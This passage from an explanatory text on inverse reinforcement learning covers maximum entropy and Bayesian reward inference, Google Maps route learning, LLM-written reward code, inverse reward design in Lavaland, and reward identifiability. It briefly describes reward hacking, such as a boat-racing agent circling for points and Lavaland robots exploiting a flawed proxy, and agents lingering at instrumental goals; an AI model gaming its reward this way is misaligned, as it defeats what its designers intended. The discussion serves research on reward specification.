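Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS data from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, covering 12 weeks, more than 3,000 hours and over 100,000 miles of driving. The world model had more than 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions between them as actions. Each trip had its own destination, but all trips shared one set of weights. The 22 features counted the miles driven on each type of road, at each speed and with each number of lanes, and the turns of each kind.

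The researchers divided the data into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, circular or noisy. They fitted the weights to a fifth of the rest and tested them on the other 7,403 trips. Each model predicted the route from only the origin and destination.

| Model | Average share of the distance predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% of the distance correct |
|---|---|---|
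| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-by-action Boltzmann model | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Lowest-cost route, using the action-by-action model's weights | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum margin planning, a later method related to Ng and Russell's, has trouble when no reward makes the recorded behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. This is common with real drivers.

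Most of the improvement over predicting the fastest route came from learning the drivers' preferences at all. The maximum entropy model matched about one percentage point more of the route distance than the best method using the action-by-action weights, a small but statistically significant difference.

That gap arises because the action-by-action model applies the Boltzmann formula separately at each junction, using the Q-value of each turn. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which share their first road. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The action-by-action model first splits the probability equally between the two opening roads, so the route that doesn't share its first road gets one half and the other two get a quarter each. On the return journey the forks come in a different order and the probabilities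 change, even though the routes and their rewards are the same. Fitting weights to real trips with this model therefore means treating such differences as preferences.

Ziebart and colleagues made the fitted weights easy to read by converting them to seconds of driving. Each new road segment, for instance, added the equivalent of 1.4 seconds to a route, on top of the segment's other penalties, so routes made up of many short roads were penalised more. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), a companion paper, used the drivers' preferences to predict the next turn, the whole route, and the destination of a trip still under way.

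### A probability for every reward

The maximum entropy method reports −1.55 for the walker's grass weight after four walks, and would report the same after four hundred walks in the same proportions. It gives no sign of how uncertain the number is. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead compute a posterior over reward functions. Their likelihood is the action-by-action Boltzmann model:

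P(a | s, R) = exp(β × Q(s, a; R)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′; R))

Q(s, a; R) is the Q-value of action a in state s if the reward is R, and the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in s. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator follows one fixed policy and is not experimenting, so they multiply the probabilities of the separate actions.

The example in the first section gave grass weights of −0.5 and −2 even odds and set β to 1. One walk round on dirt raised the probability of −2 from 0.50 to 0.77. Each such walk multiplies the odds in favour of −2 by about 3.3, so three raise the probability to 0.97. If the fourth walk crosses the grass, the probability falls to 0.85. An observer who initially considered all weights from −2 to −0.5 equally likely would find −1.55 the most probable after the same four walks, with a wide spread on either side.

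The 0.97 also depends on treating the walks as independent evidence. Three walks on one wet morning, when the grass was boggy, would give the observer little more evidence than one.

The prior lets an observer bring in other knowledge. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior if the observer knows only the range of the rewards. If most states probably have little reward, they suggest a Gaussian or Laplace prior, both of which peak at zero. For tasks with a few valuable goals, they suggest a Beta prior, which favours values near the two ends of the range. For an adventure game, they built a prior that links the rewards of neighbouring states, because whether a door is locked no longer matters to a player who already has the treasure.

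Ramachandran and Amir also proved that Ng and Russell's answer is a special case. If the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's answer is the most probable reward under a Laplace prior. That prior corresponds to the preference for simple rewards that Ng and Russell had added as a heuristic. Ramachandran and Amir recommend using the posterior's mean rather than its highest point, because the posterior often has several separate peaks.

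With two candidates the observer can compute both probabilities directly. A reward for each of a thousand states has far too many possible values for that, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples with an algorithm called PolicyWalk:

1. Pick a random reward and find the best policy for it.
2. Propose a neighbouring reward, which differs by a small amount.
3. Check whether the current policy is still the best one under the proposed reward, and if it isn't, update it.
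4. Compare the posterior probabilities of the two rewards. Move to the proposed reward if it is more probable. If it is less probable, move with a chance equal to the ratio of the two.
5. Return to step 2.

Over a long run, the walk visits each reward in proportion to its posterior probability. It uses only ratios of probabilities, so there is no need to compute P(D), the hard-to-compute denominator in Bayes' rule. Ramachandran and Amir proved that, with a uniform prior over rewards in a problem with N states, the number of steps needed grows only as N². However, their proof requires the largest permitted reward to shrink as N grows, which keeps the posterior close to the uniform prior. The proof doesn't show that the walk is fast when strong evidence has concentrated the posterior on a few rewards.

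The experiments used randomly generated worlds with 10 to 1,000 states, and demonstrators who were good but not optimal. Some had stopped learning early, and others looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method recovered rewards closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's method did, and the resulting policies lost less reward. The test suited the Bayesian method, because Ng and Russell's method assumes perfect demonstrators.

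### Planning inside the fitting loop

Maximum entropy fitting needs the expected feature counts under each new set of weights, and Bayesian sampling needs Q-values for each proposed reward. Both quantities depend on how someone with that reward would behave over the whole task. The recordings show only how someone with the true reward behaved, so the program has to solve a planning problem for every reward it tries. Ng and Russell's linear programme avoids this repeated planning because it starts with the entire policy, but their method for trajectories still requires it.

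On the walker's map, planning only means comparing −5 with −6, but Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) point out in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an ordinary Bayesian sampler may have to plan thousands of times. PolicyWalk already avoids some of this work, because a small change in the reward often leaves the best policy unchanged, and when the policy does change, a few updates are usually enough to correct it.

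Bajgar and colleagues reverse the calculation. Their algorithm, ValueWalk, proposes Q-values instead of rewards and works out the reward that each set of Q-values implies:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (expected value of the best action in the next state)

Computing Q-values from rewards requires solving for every state at once, because each value depends on the values after it. Each reward can be computed from the Q-values with only an average over the possible next states and a subtraction. The likelihood also takes little computation, because it is a formula in the Q-values, which the sampler already has.

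GAIL and AIRL, the adversarial methods in the previous section, save computation by improving the policy only a little between discriminator updates, rather than planning to completion each time.

### Route choice in Google Maps

As of 2023, the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning to a real task was route recommendation in Google Maps. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) modelled the world's roads as an MDP with 200 million states. They fitted rewards to about 110 million trips taken with navigation switched on, after removing those with loops, poor positioning data or unusual length. The features included predicted travel time, distance, speed limit, road type and surface.

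One reason for a routing service to learn a reward instead of copying drivers is that the reward for each stretch of road can be reused for every destination, while a cloned policy needs different actions for each one. Google can compute the rewards once, store them, and answer each request with a fast search for the best path.

To make the fitting computationally feasible, Barnes and colleagues split the world into regions and learned a separate reward for each. They made training 2.7 times faster by merging road segments that offer no choice of turn and restructuring the busiest junctions in the data. They saved another 16% of the time by starting the backward pass from the value of the best route from each point, which an ordinary shortest-path search finds quickly.

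Barnes and colleagues' main algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, considers every possible route for a limited number of steps, then assumes that the driver follows the single best route. A limit of 10 steps gave the most accurate routes, and training was 70% faster than with maximum entropy fitting. Even so, training the final model took 1.4 years of graphics-processor time, spread over many machines. Barnes and colleagues suggest that drivers may plan in a similar way, weighing nearby alternatives and approximating the rest.

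A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the driver's whole route. Worldwide, the fastest route matched 38.9% of car trips. Adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads raised this to 42.8%, and using the learned reward instead raised it to 49.6%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers in nine test cities, the match rate was 44.8% with hand-tuned penalties and 55.6% with the learned reward.

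The form of the reward mattered much more than the choice of algorithm. For cars in the nine cities, maximum entropy, Bayesian and receding horizon fitting all scored between 45.2% and 45.5% when the reward was a weighted sum of features, and between 49.9% and 50.3% when it combined a neural network with a separate adjustment for every stretch of road. The new algorithm led the next best by about 0.2 percentage points, and Barnes and colleagues used a significance threshold of 0.122, looser than the usual 0.05.

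A good fit doesn't guarantee a correct account of what people want, as one of those 360 million separate adjustments shows. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, which is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the program gave it a large positive adjustment. The adjustment improves the recommendations, but it corrects an error in the world model rather than capturing a preference for gated roads. Barnes and colleagues accept that their system will learn some rewards that do not match users' true preferences. The drivers also had a navigation app running, so some of them were probably following its suggestions, which the fitting would also treat as preference.

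### Rewards written as code

A reward with 360 million parameters is impossible to read. In *GRACE* (Generating Rewards As Code), first released in October 2025, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026) have a large language model write the reward as a short Python program.

The language model first receives some expert trajectories and some from a random policy, and writes a set of candidate reward programs. An evolutionary search then improves them. It scores each candidate by how well it separates the recorded expert states from the others, using the same measure as AIRL, so it doesn't need to train a policy for each one. The search gives the language model the code of a promising candidate, along with states that the candidate scored badly. The language model writes a revised version, and the search keeps the best 20 or so. If necessary, a policy trained on the best reward supplies new trajectories,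 which join the random ones as negative examples and expose loopholes in the reward.

Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE on 20 levels of BabyAI, a grid world with instructions such as "go to the red ball". They trained a policy on each inferred reward and compared it with one trained by GAIL and one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. GRACE equalled or beat GAIL on every level, though it had only 8 expert trajectories per task and GAIL had 2,000. Training on a single GRACE reward for many tasks gave a success rate of 92%, against 31% for GAIL and 95% for the true reward. On a few levels GRACE beat the true reward, probably because its programs also reward progress, while the true reward is given only on success. The comparison with GAIL was uneven in one respect, because GRACE's programs used a table listing the object in each cell, while GAIL's discriminator took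 images as input.

The advantage was smaller on simulated robots, where the state is a long list of numbers. The table gives average returns over five runs. GRACE used the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B here, and results with GPT-4o were similar.

| Robot | True reward | GRACE | GAIL, 200 trajectories | AIRL, 200 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,106 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,229 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
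| Ant | 6,239 | 6,085 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,921 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

GRACE's leads on Hopper and Walker are within the variation between runs, and on Humanoid both older methods beat it. Sapora and colleagues think the language model does poorly with so many numbers at once. Recovering each robot's reward took about 2,000 language model calls.

The third test used recordings of people operating the clock app on Android phones. GRACE's program for setting a timer gives a reward of 0.2 for opening the timer tab, up to 0.7 more for entering the correct digits in order, and 100 for the exact time. According to a comment in the code, the right digits count as success even if nobody has started the timer, so a person reading it can decide whether that is what they meant.

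Readable code can still be wrong or uninformative. On a BabyAI level that requires opening two doors in a particular order, GRACE often wrote rewards that ignored the order. Sapora and colleagues say that one relevant counterexample is enough to fix such a mistake, but someone has to notice one or the learner has to come across one by chance. The reward for Hopper, a one-legged robot, gives a bonus when the first two numbers in the state are negative, with a comment that expert states are typically negative there. The rule is easy to follow, but it describes how the expert's numbers differ from the learner's without referring to hopping.

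## Inferring the intended reward from a written one

Engineers who train a program by reinforcement learning often write its reward by hand. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) surveyed teams that had trained driving programs. All eight teams that described their process had written a weighted sum of features, then adjusted the weights or the features by trial and error until the program drove acceptably. Such tuning shows only that the reward produces good behaviour in the situations the engineers tried. Inverse reward design treats a written reward as evidence about what the engineers wanted in those situations, and leaves open what they would have wanted in others.

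### The designer's problem and its inverse

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues begin with the problem the designer faces, which has four parts:

- the true reward, which the designer knows implicitly but may fail to write down correctly
- a world model of the training environment, meaning the one the designer has in mind
- the set of proxy rewards the designer could write
- an agent model, which gives the probability of each trajectory the robot might take in that environment if it pursued a given proxy

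The designer wants the proxy reward that leads to the best behaviour, judged by the true reward. In Singh and colleagues' 2010 version of this problem, the agent had limited abilities, not the designer. A robot that can plan only one step ahead may do better when it earns points for getting closer to the gate, even if its designer only cares whether it gets there.

In the inverse problem, the observer knows everything on this list except the true reward, for which they have a written proxy and a set of candidates. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the set of candidates can differ from the set of possible proxies. For example, a designer may have only three sliders to adjust, while the true reward depends on things that have no slider.

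To turn the assumption that designers tend to write proxies that work well in the training environment into a formula, let w be the true weights and w̃ the written ones. Let f(w̃) be the average feature counts that a robot pursuing w̃ would collect in the training environment. The true value of writing w̃ is then w · f(w̃), and the Boltzmann formula gives:

P(w̃ | w) = exp(β × w · f(w̃)) / Z(w)

Z(w) = Σ exp(β × w · f(v))

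The sum runs over every proxy v the designer could have written, and β now measures how good the designer is at choosing a reward. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior.

### Grass and lava

The designer in the first section wrote −1 per step and −2 per grass cell for the walker's map, which has no lava. Suppose the proxy also gives 0 per lava cell. The true grass weight is either −0.5 or −2 and the true lava weight is either 0 or −4, with all four combinations equally likely beforehand. To keep the arithmetic short, β is 1, the designer could have written only −0.5 or −2 for grass, and the robot always takes the best route for its proxy.

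A robot given the proxy reward −2 goes round on dirt, and a robot given −0.5 crosses the grass. Choosing between the two proxies is therefore the same as choosing between the walker's two routes, and the posterior probability of −2 is 0.77, as it was after watching one walk round on dirt.

The probabilities for the lava weight stay at 50/50 between 0 and −4. No route on this map touches lava, so the lava count in f is 0 for every proxy, and the likelihood is the same under either weight. Now suppose lava replaces the two grass cells on a new map. A robot that takes the proxy literally values the straight route at −4 and the dirt route at −6, so it walks through the lava. If the true lava weight is −4, that route is worth −12. A robot with the posterior still represents its uncertainty about the lava weight. A later section covers how it should act on that uncertainty, for instance by planning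 cautiously or asking the designer.

The even odds on lava come entirely from the prior. An engineer who began with a 1% probability that lava is harmful would still put it at 1% afterwards. A conference reviewer of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper asked what to do about the prior, and did not expect a universal answer.

The same reasoning would also ignore a deliberate warning about lava. If the designer had written −4 for lava, the likelihood would still be the same for both true weights, because the map has no lava. Ignoring the written number makes sense when the designer left it at its default value, but it is a mistake when the designer thought about lava and chose the number on purpose. The training environment in the formula therefore has to include every situation the designer considered, and the maps used for testing may not cover them all.

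Reconstructing the training environment can be hard even for published research. Of the ten driving papers that *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* examined, only one thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end an episode. The researchers had to write to the other teams to get the missing details.

### Two ways to approximate the posterior

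With two possible proxies, Z(w) has two terms. In practice, weights can take any value, so the sum becomes an integral over infinitely many proxies, and computing each proxy's contribution requires working out how a robot pursuing it would behave.

Samplers such as PolicyWalk avoid computing the denominator of Bayes' rule by comparing candidate rewards in pairs. But Z(w) depends on w, so it doesn't cancel in these comparisons. Statisticians call such a posterior doubly intractable because neither the overall denominator nor the likelihood can be computed exactly.

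One approximation replaces all possible proxies with a random sample of them. The program plans once in the training environment for each sampled proxy v, stores the feature counts f(v), and uses:

Ẑ(w) = exp(β × w · f(w)) + Σ exp(β × w · f(v))

The extra term at the front represents a designer who writes the true weights. (The 2017 paper prints this term without its exponential. Hadfield-Menell's *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives the corrected version.) Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the term helped in practice, probably because the largest term dominates a sum of exponentials. No behaviour scores higher under w than the behaviour that is best for w, so omitting this term from a small sample can distort the sum the most. Suppose the true grass weight is −2 and the sample contains only −0.5 and −0.8, which both send the robot across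 the grass. Without the extra term, the formula gives the written proxy an impossible probability of 3.7. With it, the figure is 0.79. Including the term requires solving one more planning problem for every candidate w.

The other approximation turns the proxy into pretended demonstrations. The robot works out how it would behave in the training environment under w̃, records the feature counts f(w̃), and then runs maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning as if it had received β demonstrations with those counts. In the formula, this replaces Z(w) with a sum over trajectories raised to the power β:

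Z(w) ≈ ( Σ exp(w · f_ξ) )^β

Here f_ξ is the list of feature counts for the trajectory ξ. An observer who trusts the designer more sets a higher β, which amounts to imagining more demonstrations. This version doesn't need a list of possible proxies, and the backward pass from the previous section can compute the sum.

On the walker's map with β at 1, the pretended demonstration gives 0.77 whatever else the designer could have written. The exact model does take the alternatives into account:

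| Grass weights the designer could have written | Probability that the true grass weight is −2, after the designer writes −2 |
|---|---|
| −0.5 or −2 | 0.77 |
| −0.5, −0.8 or −2 | 0.84 |
| −0.5, −2 or −3 | 0.69 |

A weight of −0.8 also sends the robot across the grass. With two such options, a careless designer is less likely to accidentally choose a reward that keeps the robot on dirt, so writing −2 becomes stronger evidence. A weight of −3 sends the robot around on dirt, so including it as an option makes such accidents more likely and the evidence weaker.

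The approximations can also differ when there are only two possible proxies. At β = 3, the exact posterior is 0.95, while three pretend demonstrations give 0.97. These gaps are small, but they come from a quantity that an engineer has to guess, because nobody records the rewards a designer could have written but didn't.

In both approximations, as in the exact model, adding the same bonus to every trajectory does not make a candidate reward more likely, because the numerator and the normalising constant grow by the same factor.

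### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid with dirt, grass, lava and a target to reach. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. There were four conditions:

| Condition | What the robot senses | How the proxy goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effect | One indicator for each type of terrain, including lava | The designer never considered lava, so the lava weight is arbitrary |
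| Reward hacking | Readings from two sensors, which always agree in training | Lava looks like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per cell, whose average and spread depend on the terrain | The designer fits a reward to examples of dirt, grass and target only |
| Classifier features | The output of a classifier trained on dirt, grass and target | The classifier has to assign each lava cell to one of the three |

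Reward hacking means scoring well on the written reward by exploiting a flaw in it. For example, a program playing a boat-racing game went in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. Points and winning had seemed to go together, as Lavaland's two sensors do until the robot meets lava.

In the first two conditions, the researchers picked the proxy at random. In the other two, they aimed for a reward of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. For raw observations, they sampled 1,000 examples of the three terrains and fitted a linear reward to them. For classifier features, they used the three numbers as weights on the classifier's output.

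The experiments measured the share of test runs in which the robot entered lava. Robots that planned cautiously with the posterior entered it less often than robots that optimised the proxy literally. The results for raw observations were much like those in the simpler conditions, even though the robot had no lava indicator whose weight could be uncertain. Rewards that penalise readings like lava's explain the designer's proxy as well as rewards that don't, so the posterior contains both, and a cautious planner avoids lava.

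Every method did much worse with classifier features. The reward then depends on the classifier's label for each cell, and on a map with many lava cells the classifier has a fair chance of labelling at least one of them as the target. A literal robot then heads for that cell. The inference is also harder, because classification is a nonlinear transformation of the observations. The program has to both find a linear reward that reproduces the designer's intended behaviour and work out how uncertain that reward is. The first task is easy when the proxy is already linear in the observations.

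These experiments don't separate the effects of the inference from those of the cautious planning, since the comparison robot had neither. A robot could also avoid lava by never moving, and the reported shares don't measure how often the robots reached the target or how far they went out of their way.

All the candidate rewards in Lavaland are weighted sums of features. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the method can't be expected to work unless the prior gives some probability to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. Their example is terrain described by its red, green and blue values. Under a weighted sum, a colour halfway between two others gets the average of their rewards, so no choice of weights can give lava a very low reward if its colour lies halfway between those of two harmless terrains. The posterior would then be spread over rewards that are all wrong, and a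 robot could be completely confident that lava is safe.

### One reward for each environment

No person wrote a reward in the Lavaland experiments, and another reviewer of the 2017 paper wanted to see the method used on a realistic problem with a human-written reward. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) reports a study with people, but its aim was to make rewards easier to write.

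A designer usually looks for one reward that works in every training environment, but a change that fixes the robot's behaviour in one environment often spoils it in another. Ratner and colleagues let the designer write a separate reward for each environment. Suppose a designer wants the robot to take the dirt detour on the walker's original map but cross the grass on the map with the 9-step detour. A single reward for both maps needs a grass penalty between 1 and 2.5. A designer working on one map at a time could set the penalty to 5 for the original map and 0.1 for the other. Neither number is close to right, but the two together are evidence that the true penalty probably lies in that range.

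To combine the rewards, Ratner and colleagues multiply the likelihoods from inverse reward design:

P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃ₙ) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃₁ | w) × … × P(w̃ₙ | w)

Each factor uses its own environment. The robot then maximises expected reward under this posterior. When the reward is a weighted sum, this is the same as planning with the average weights.

In the first study, 30 people recruited online used sliders to set rewards for five grid maps. The researchers showed them the trajectory that a hidden true reward would produce and asked them to set a reward that reproduced it. Everyone tried both methods. The researchers measured regret, the amount of true reward lost, on 100 new maps. Writing a separate reward for each map took less time and led to less regret, and people rated it easier to use, with an average of 5.49 compared with 2.35 for the other method. In the second study, 60 people did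 the same for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Averaged over both studies, the separate method took 51% less time and led to 70% less regret.

Some of that improvement could have come from the Bayesian inference rather than from splitting up the task, so Ratner and colleagues also ran the inference on the single rewards. This reduced the single rewards' regret on the grid maps, but the separate rewards still did significantly better in both studies.

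Follow-up studies with 240 more people showed when the advantage shrinks. When every map contained all five types of terrain, designers had to set every weight each time, and the two methods performed about the same. They also performed about the same when each map had only two types, because the task was easy either way. The saving in time was clear with five maps but not with three, seven or nine. Maps on which only a narrow range of rewards gave the right trajectory were harder for designers but led to lower regret, because a reward that works on such a map gives more information about the true one.

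The participants saw the trajectory they were meant to produce, so the studies tested how well people can turn a known goal into numbers. Designers in practice also have to decide what they want, or find out what someone else wants. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), 11 practitioners had to choose rewards to satisfy another person's preferences. They worked in Hungry-Thirsty, a small test world where Booth and colleagues had earlier found that practitioners struggle to design rewards.

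### When designers repeat a mistake

Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the designer's errors on different maps are independent, given the true reward. Suppose the true grass penalty is 0.5, but the designer habitually overstates penalties and writes 2 on five maps like the original. Each written reward multiplies the odds in favour of 2 by about 3.3, so the posterior probability of this wrong answer rises above 99%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list the independence assumption among their model's limitations and propose studying systematic errors.

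*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an error that designers might well repeat, rewarding a step towards the goal as if it were a goal itself. In its main example, an agent can earn a very large reward by reaching a terminal goal, but must then spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the proxy also gives even a small reward for an instrumental goal, a useful stage on the way, the agent can earn a higher average reward by staying at that stage forever.

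The likelihood formula handles this kind of error badly. It assumes that an approximately competent designer chose the behaviour the proxy produces in training, so if the robot would also linger there, the posterior shifts towards reward functions that score lingering highly. The designer has to notice the problem and rewrite the proxy. Trial-and-error tuning gives designers a chance to do this, but only for faults that show up in the environments they try.

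### How much a fixed reward would have to specify

A more careful designer might not solve the problem. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that writing down a safe reward in advance for a capable enough agent takes an impractical amount of information. In their model, the designer fixes a proxy reward that scores outcomes. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

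They define a result as catastrophic if its average true reward falls below a threshold t, set between the levels achieved by two kinds of agent. The first acts without knowing anything about its environment or the designer's wishes. It is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained humanoid robot that falls over and lies there. The second is highly capable but optimises a reward unrelated to the designer's wishes, so it may rearrange the world into something nobody wants.

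Their main theorem gives the least information, in bits, that the proxy must carry about the true reward if the result is to stay above the threshold:

bits ≥ (1 / a) × [ t × log₂(t / q) + (1 − t) × log₂((1 − t) / (1 − q)) ]

Here q is the average true reward from optimising an unrelated reward, plus half its standard deviation. The number a is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, for the outcome where that average is highest. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the proxy has to rank about 1/a safe outcomes as a contingency plan.

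The size of the bound depends heavily on these numbers. With t at 0.5, q at 0.01 and a at one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent, where describing one outcome might take terabytes and the plan would need millions or billions of outcomes. But a designer needs only enough bits to pick out some safe outcome, and that takes terabytes only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare.

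The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so the agent learns nothing about one outcome from finding out that a similar one is bad. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by allowing known groups of outcomes to share a reward. The bound then depends on how easily the agent can reach a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that the grouping may not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be ones that can be reached in the same environments.

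These results establish a lower bound on the information the designer must provide, under stated conditions, for an agent that knows its environment and optimises a fixed reward without limit. A third theorem shows that limiting optimisation can help. However few bits the designer provides, some combination of a proxy and a limited degree of optimisation lets the agent do better than an uninformed one, as long as uninformed policies are not all equally good. The theorem doesn't provide a method for finding either the proxy or the right degree of optimisation.

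Inverse reward design is still subject to the bound if the robot computes its posterior once, before it learns about the new environment, and then maximises the average reward under that posterior. This average is another fixed reward, and it contains no more information about the designer's wishes than the proxy and the training environment provided. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the reward as the agent works, but leave open when that would prevent catastrophe.

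*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proposes keeping the written reward and adding a correction learned from people's comparisons of pairs of trajectories. Training pushes the correction towards zero on pairs that the written reward already ranks as people do, so most of the learning concerns pairs that the written reward gets wrong. The method needs no theory of how the designer chose the written reward, but people have to compare trajectories that expose the fault, so comparing walks on a map without lava can't correct the lava weight.

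### Reading a reward as a remark

Someone who says that some of the apples are red usually means that not all of them are, although the sentence would still be true if they all were. Listeners draw this conclusion because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Linguists call such reasoning pragmatic, and recent models of it use Bayes' rule twice. In these models, a literal listener takes words at their dictionary meaning. A speaker chooses words for their effect on that listener, and a pragmatic listener works backwards from the words to what the speaker probably meant.

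Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the designer to the speaker and a robot that optimises the proxy to the literal listener. Inference over true rewards then corresponds to pragmatic listening. The table of possible grass weights shows the same effect as the apples, since the meaning of what the designer wrote depends on what else they could have written.

*Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to ordinary language. In its model, speakers choose the remark that will lead the listener to act best, and they differ in how far ahead they look. In simulations, speakers who thought mainly about the present situation tended to give instructions, such as "take the dirt path", while those who thought mainly about unknown future situations tended to describe the reward, as in "grass is bad". The pragmatic listener infers both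 the reward and how far ahead the speaker is looking.

The same idea might help interpret the lava weight. A designer with a short horizon who gave lava a weight of 0 probably wasn't thinking about lava, whereas one with a long horizon chose the 0 deliberately. The 2017 model assumes that designers care only about the training environment, so it always treats the 0 as if the designer hadn't considered lava.

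### Other acts as evidence

Reward-rational choice, the framework by Jeon and colleagues described in the first section, treats many kinds of evidence as choices. It also needs a grounding function, which translates each option into trajectories that a reward function can score. A sentence, for example, has no reward of its own, so the grounding function maps it to the trajectories that comply with it.

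| What the person does | What they could have done | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers one of two trajectories | Chosen either one | That trajectory |
| Pushes a moving robot arm | Pushed it any other way, or not at all | The original path, bent smoothly to pass through the new point |
| Switches the robot off | Left it running | Standing still from then on, or carrying on |
| Gives an instruction | Given any other instruction | All trajectories that comply, with equal probability |
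| Writes a reward | Written any other proxy | What the robot would do with it in the training environment |
| Praises or scolds the robot | The opposite | What the robot did (praise), or what the person had expected (scolding) |

The entry for praise is based on experiments in which people judged a robot against their expectations rather than on an absolute scale. An untouched carpet next to a paved path is the same kind of evidence as the row of shoes by the door. People have probably been avoiding the carpet, and a robot can infer that it should avoid it too.

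The instructions a person could have given but didn't are evidence of what they want. A robot that stands still complies perfectly with "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would have told it to. Jeon and colleagues show that treating an instruction as a choice among possible instructions gives the same model that linguists use for pragmatic reasoning.

An observer can combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying their likelihoods, because each act has a likelihood of the same form. On the walker's map, the written grass weight of −2 gave a posterior of 0.77. If a user then sees both routes and prefers the dirt one, the odds grow by another factor of 3.3 and the probability rises to 0.91. A robot can also work out which kind of evidence it would learn most from. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations were the most informative while little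 was known about the reward, and comparisons became more useful later, for fine-tuning.

The kind of feedback a person chooses is informative too. If someone switches a robot off when they could have nudged it or told it what to do instead, the robot was probably doing something a nudge would not have fixed.

Each of these inferences relies on a model of the person, and multiplying them assumes the acts are independent given the reward. If the designer and the user share a mistaken belief about the lawn, the 0.91 is too high. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with the wrong model of people could learn a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand. Learning from users also takes some control away from designers. That may suit a household robot, but the designers of a self-driving car may need to limit what passengers can teach it.

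## Checking what the evidence cannot settle

More recordings of behaviour usually make an inferred reward function more certain, but some reward functions lead to exactly the same behaviour, so no number of recordings can distinguish them. To identify these functions, theorists assume the observer has unlimited data, an accurate world model and a correct model of how the agent chooses its actions. The evidence cannot settle anything the observer still does not know under these assumptions.

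A world with two states can show the main results. A walker is on the near or far bank of a stream and can stay or cross at each step. Each step of staying on the far bank earns 1, and everything else earns 0. The walk never ends and the discount factor is 0.9, so staying on the far bank forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. From the near bank, crossing at once and then staying is worth 9.

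Now suppose that every step earns 1, whatever the walker does. Every policy is worth 10, so every policy is optimal. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) mentions this constant reward as a pathological explanation of a perfect demonstrator, because it fits anything the demonstrator does. It can't explain a Boltzmann-rational walker who is more likely to take one action than another, because such a walker takes actions of equal value with equal probability.

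### Three changes that keep the ranking

In general, a reward R(s, a, s′) can depend on the state, the action and the next state. Positive scaling multiplies all of it by a positive number c:

R₂(s, a, s′) = c × R₁(s, a, s′)

If staying on the far bank earns 3 instead of 1, every policy's total triples and their order stays the same.

Potential shaping moves reward from one moment to another. It gives each state a number Φ, its potential, and adds a payment for each change of state:

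R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the far bank has a potential of 10 and the near bank 0, crossing to the far bank gives a reward of 9, staying there gives 1 + 9 − 10 = 0, and crossing back gives −10. A walker who crosses and comes straight back gains 9, then loses 10 one step later, which discounting reduces to 9. Along any route, the added terms cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which is the same for every policy.

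Redistribution over successor states, which Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) defined in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, changes the reward for particular outcomes but keeps each action's average:

Σ P(s′ | s, a) × R₂(s, a, s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × R₁(s, a, s′)

Suppose half of all attempts to reach the far bank fail and leave the walker on the near bank. One reward function gives 2 for a success and 0 for a failure, and another swaps these values. Both average 1 per attempt, and the walker can choose whether to try but not whether to succeed, so both lead to the same behaviour. Redistributing reward in this way can also give any value to an outcome that never happens.

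### What ideal data would identify

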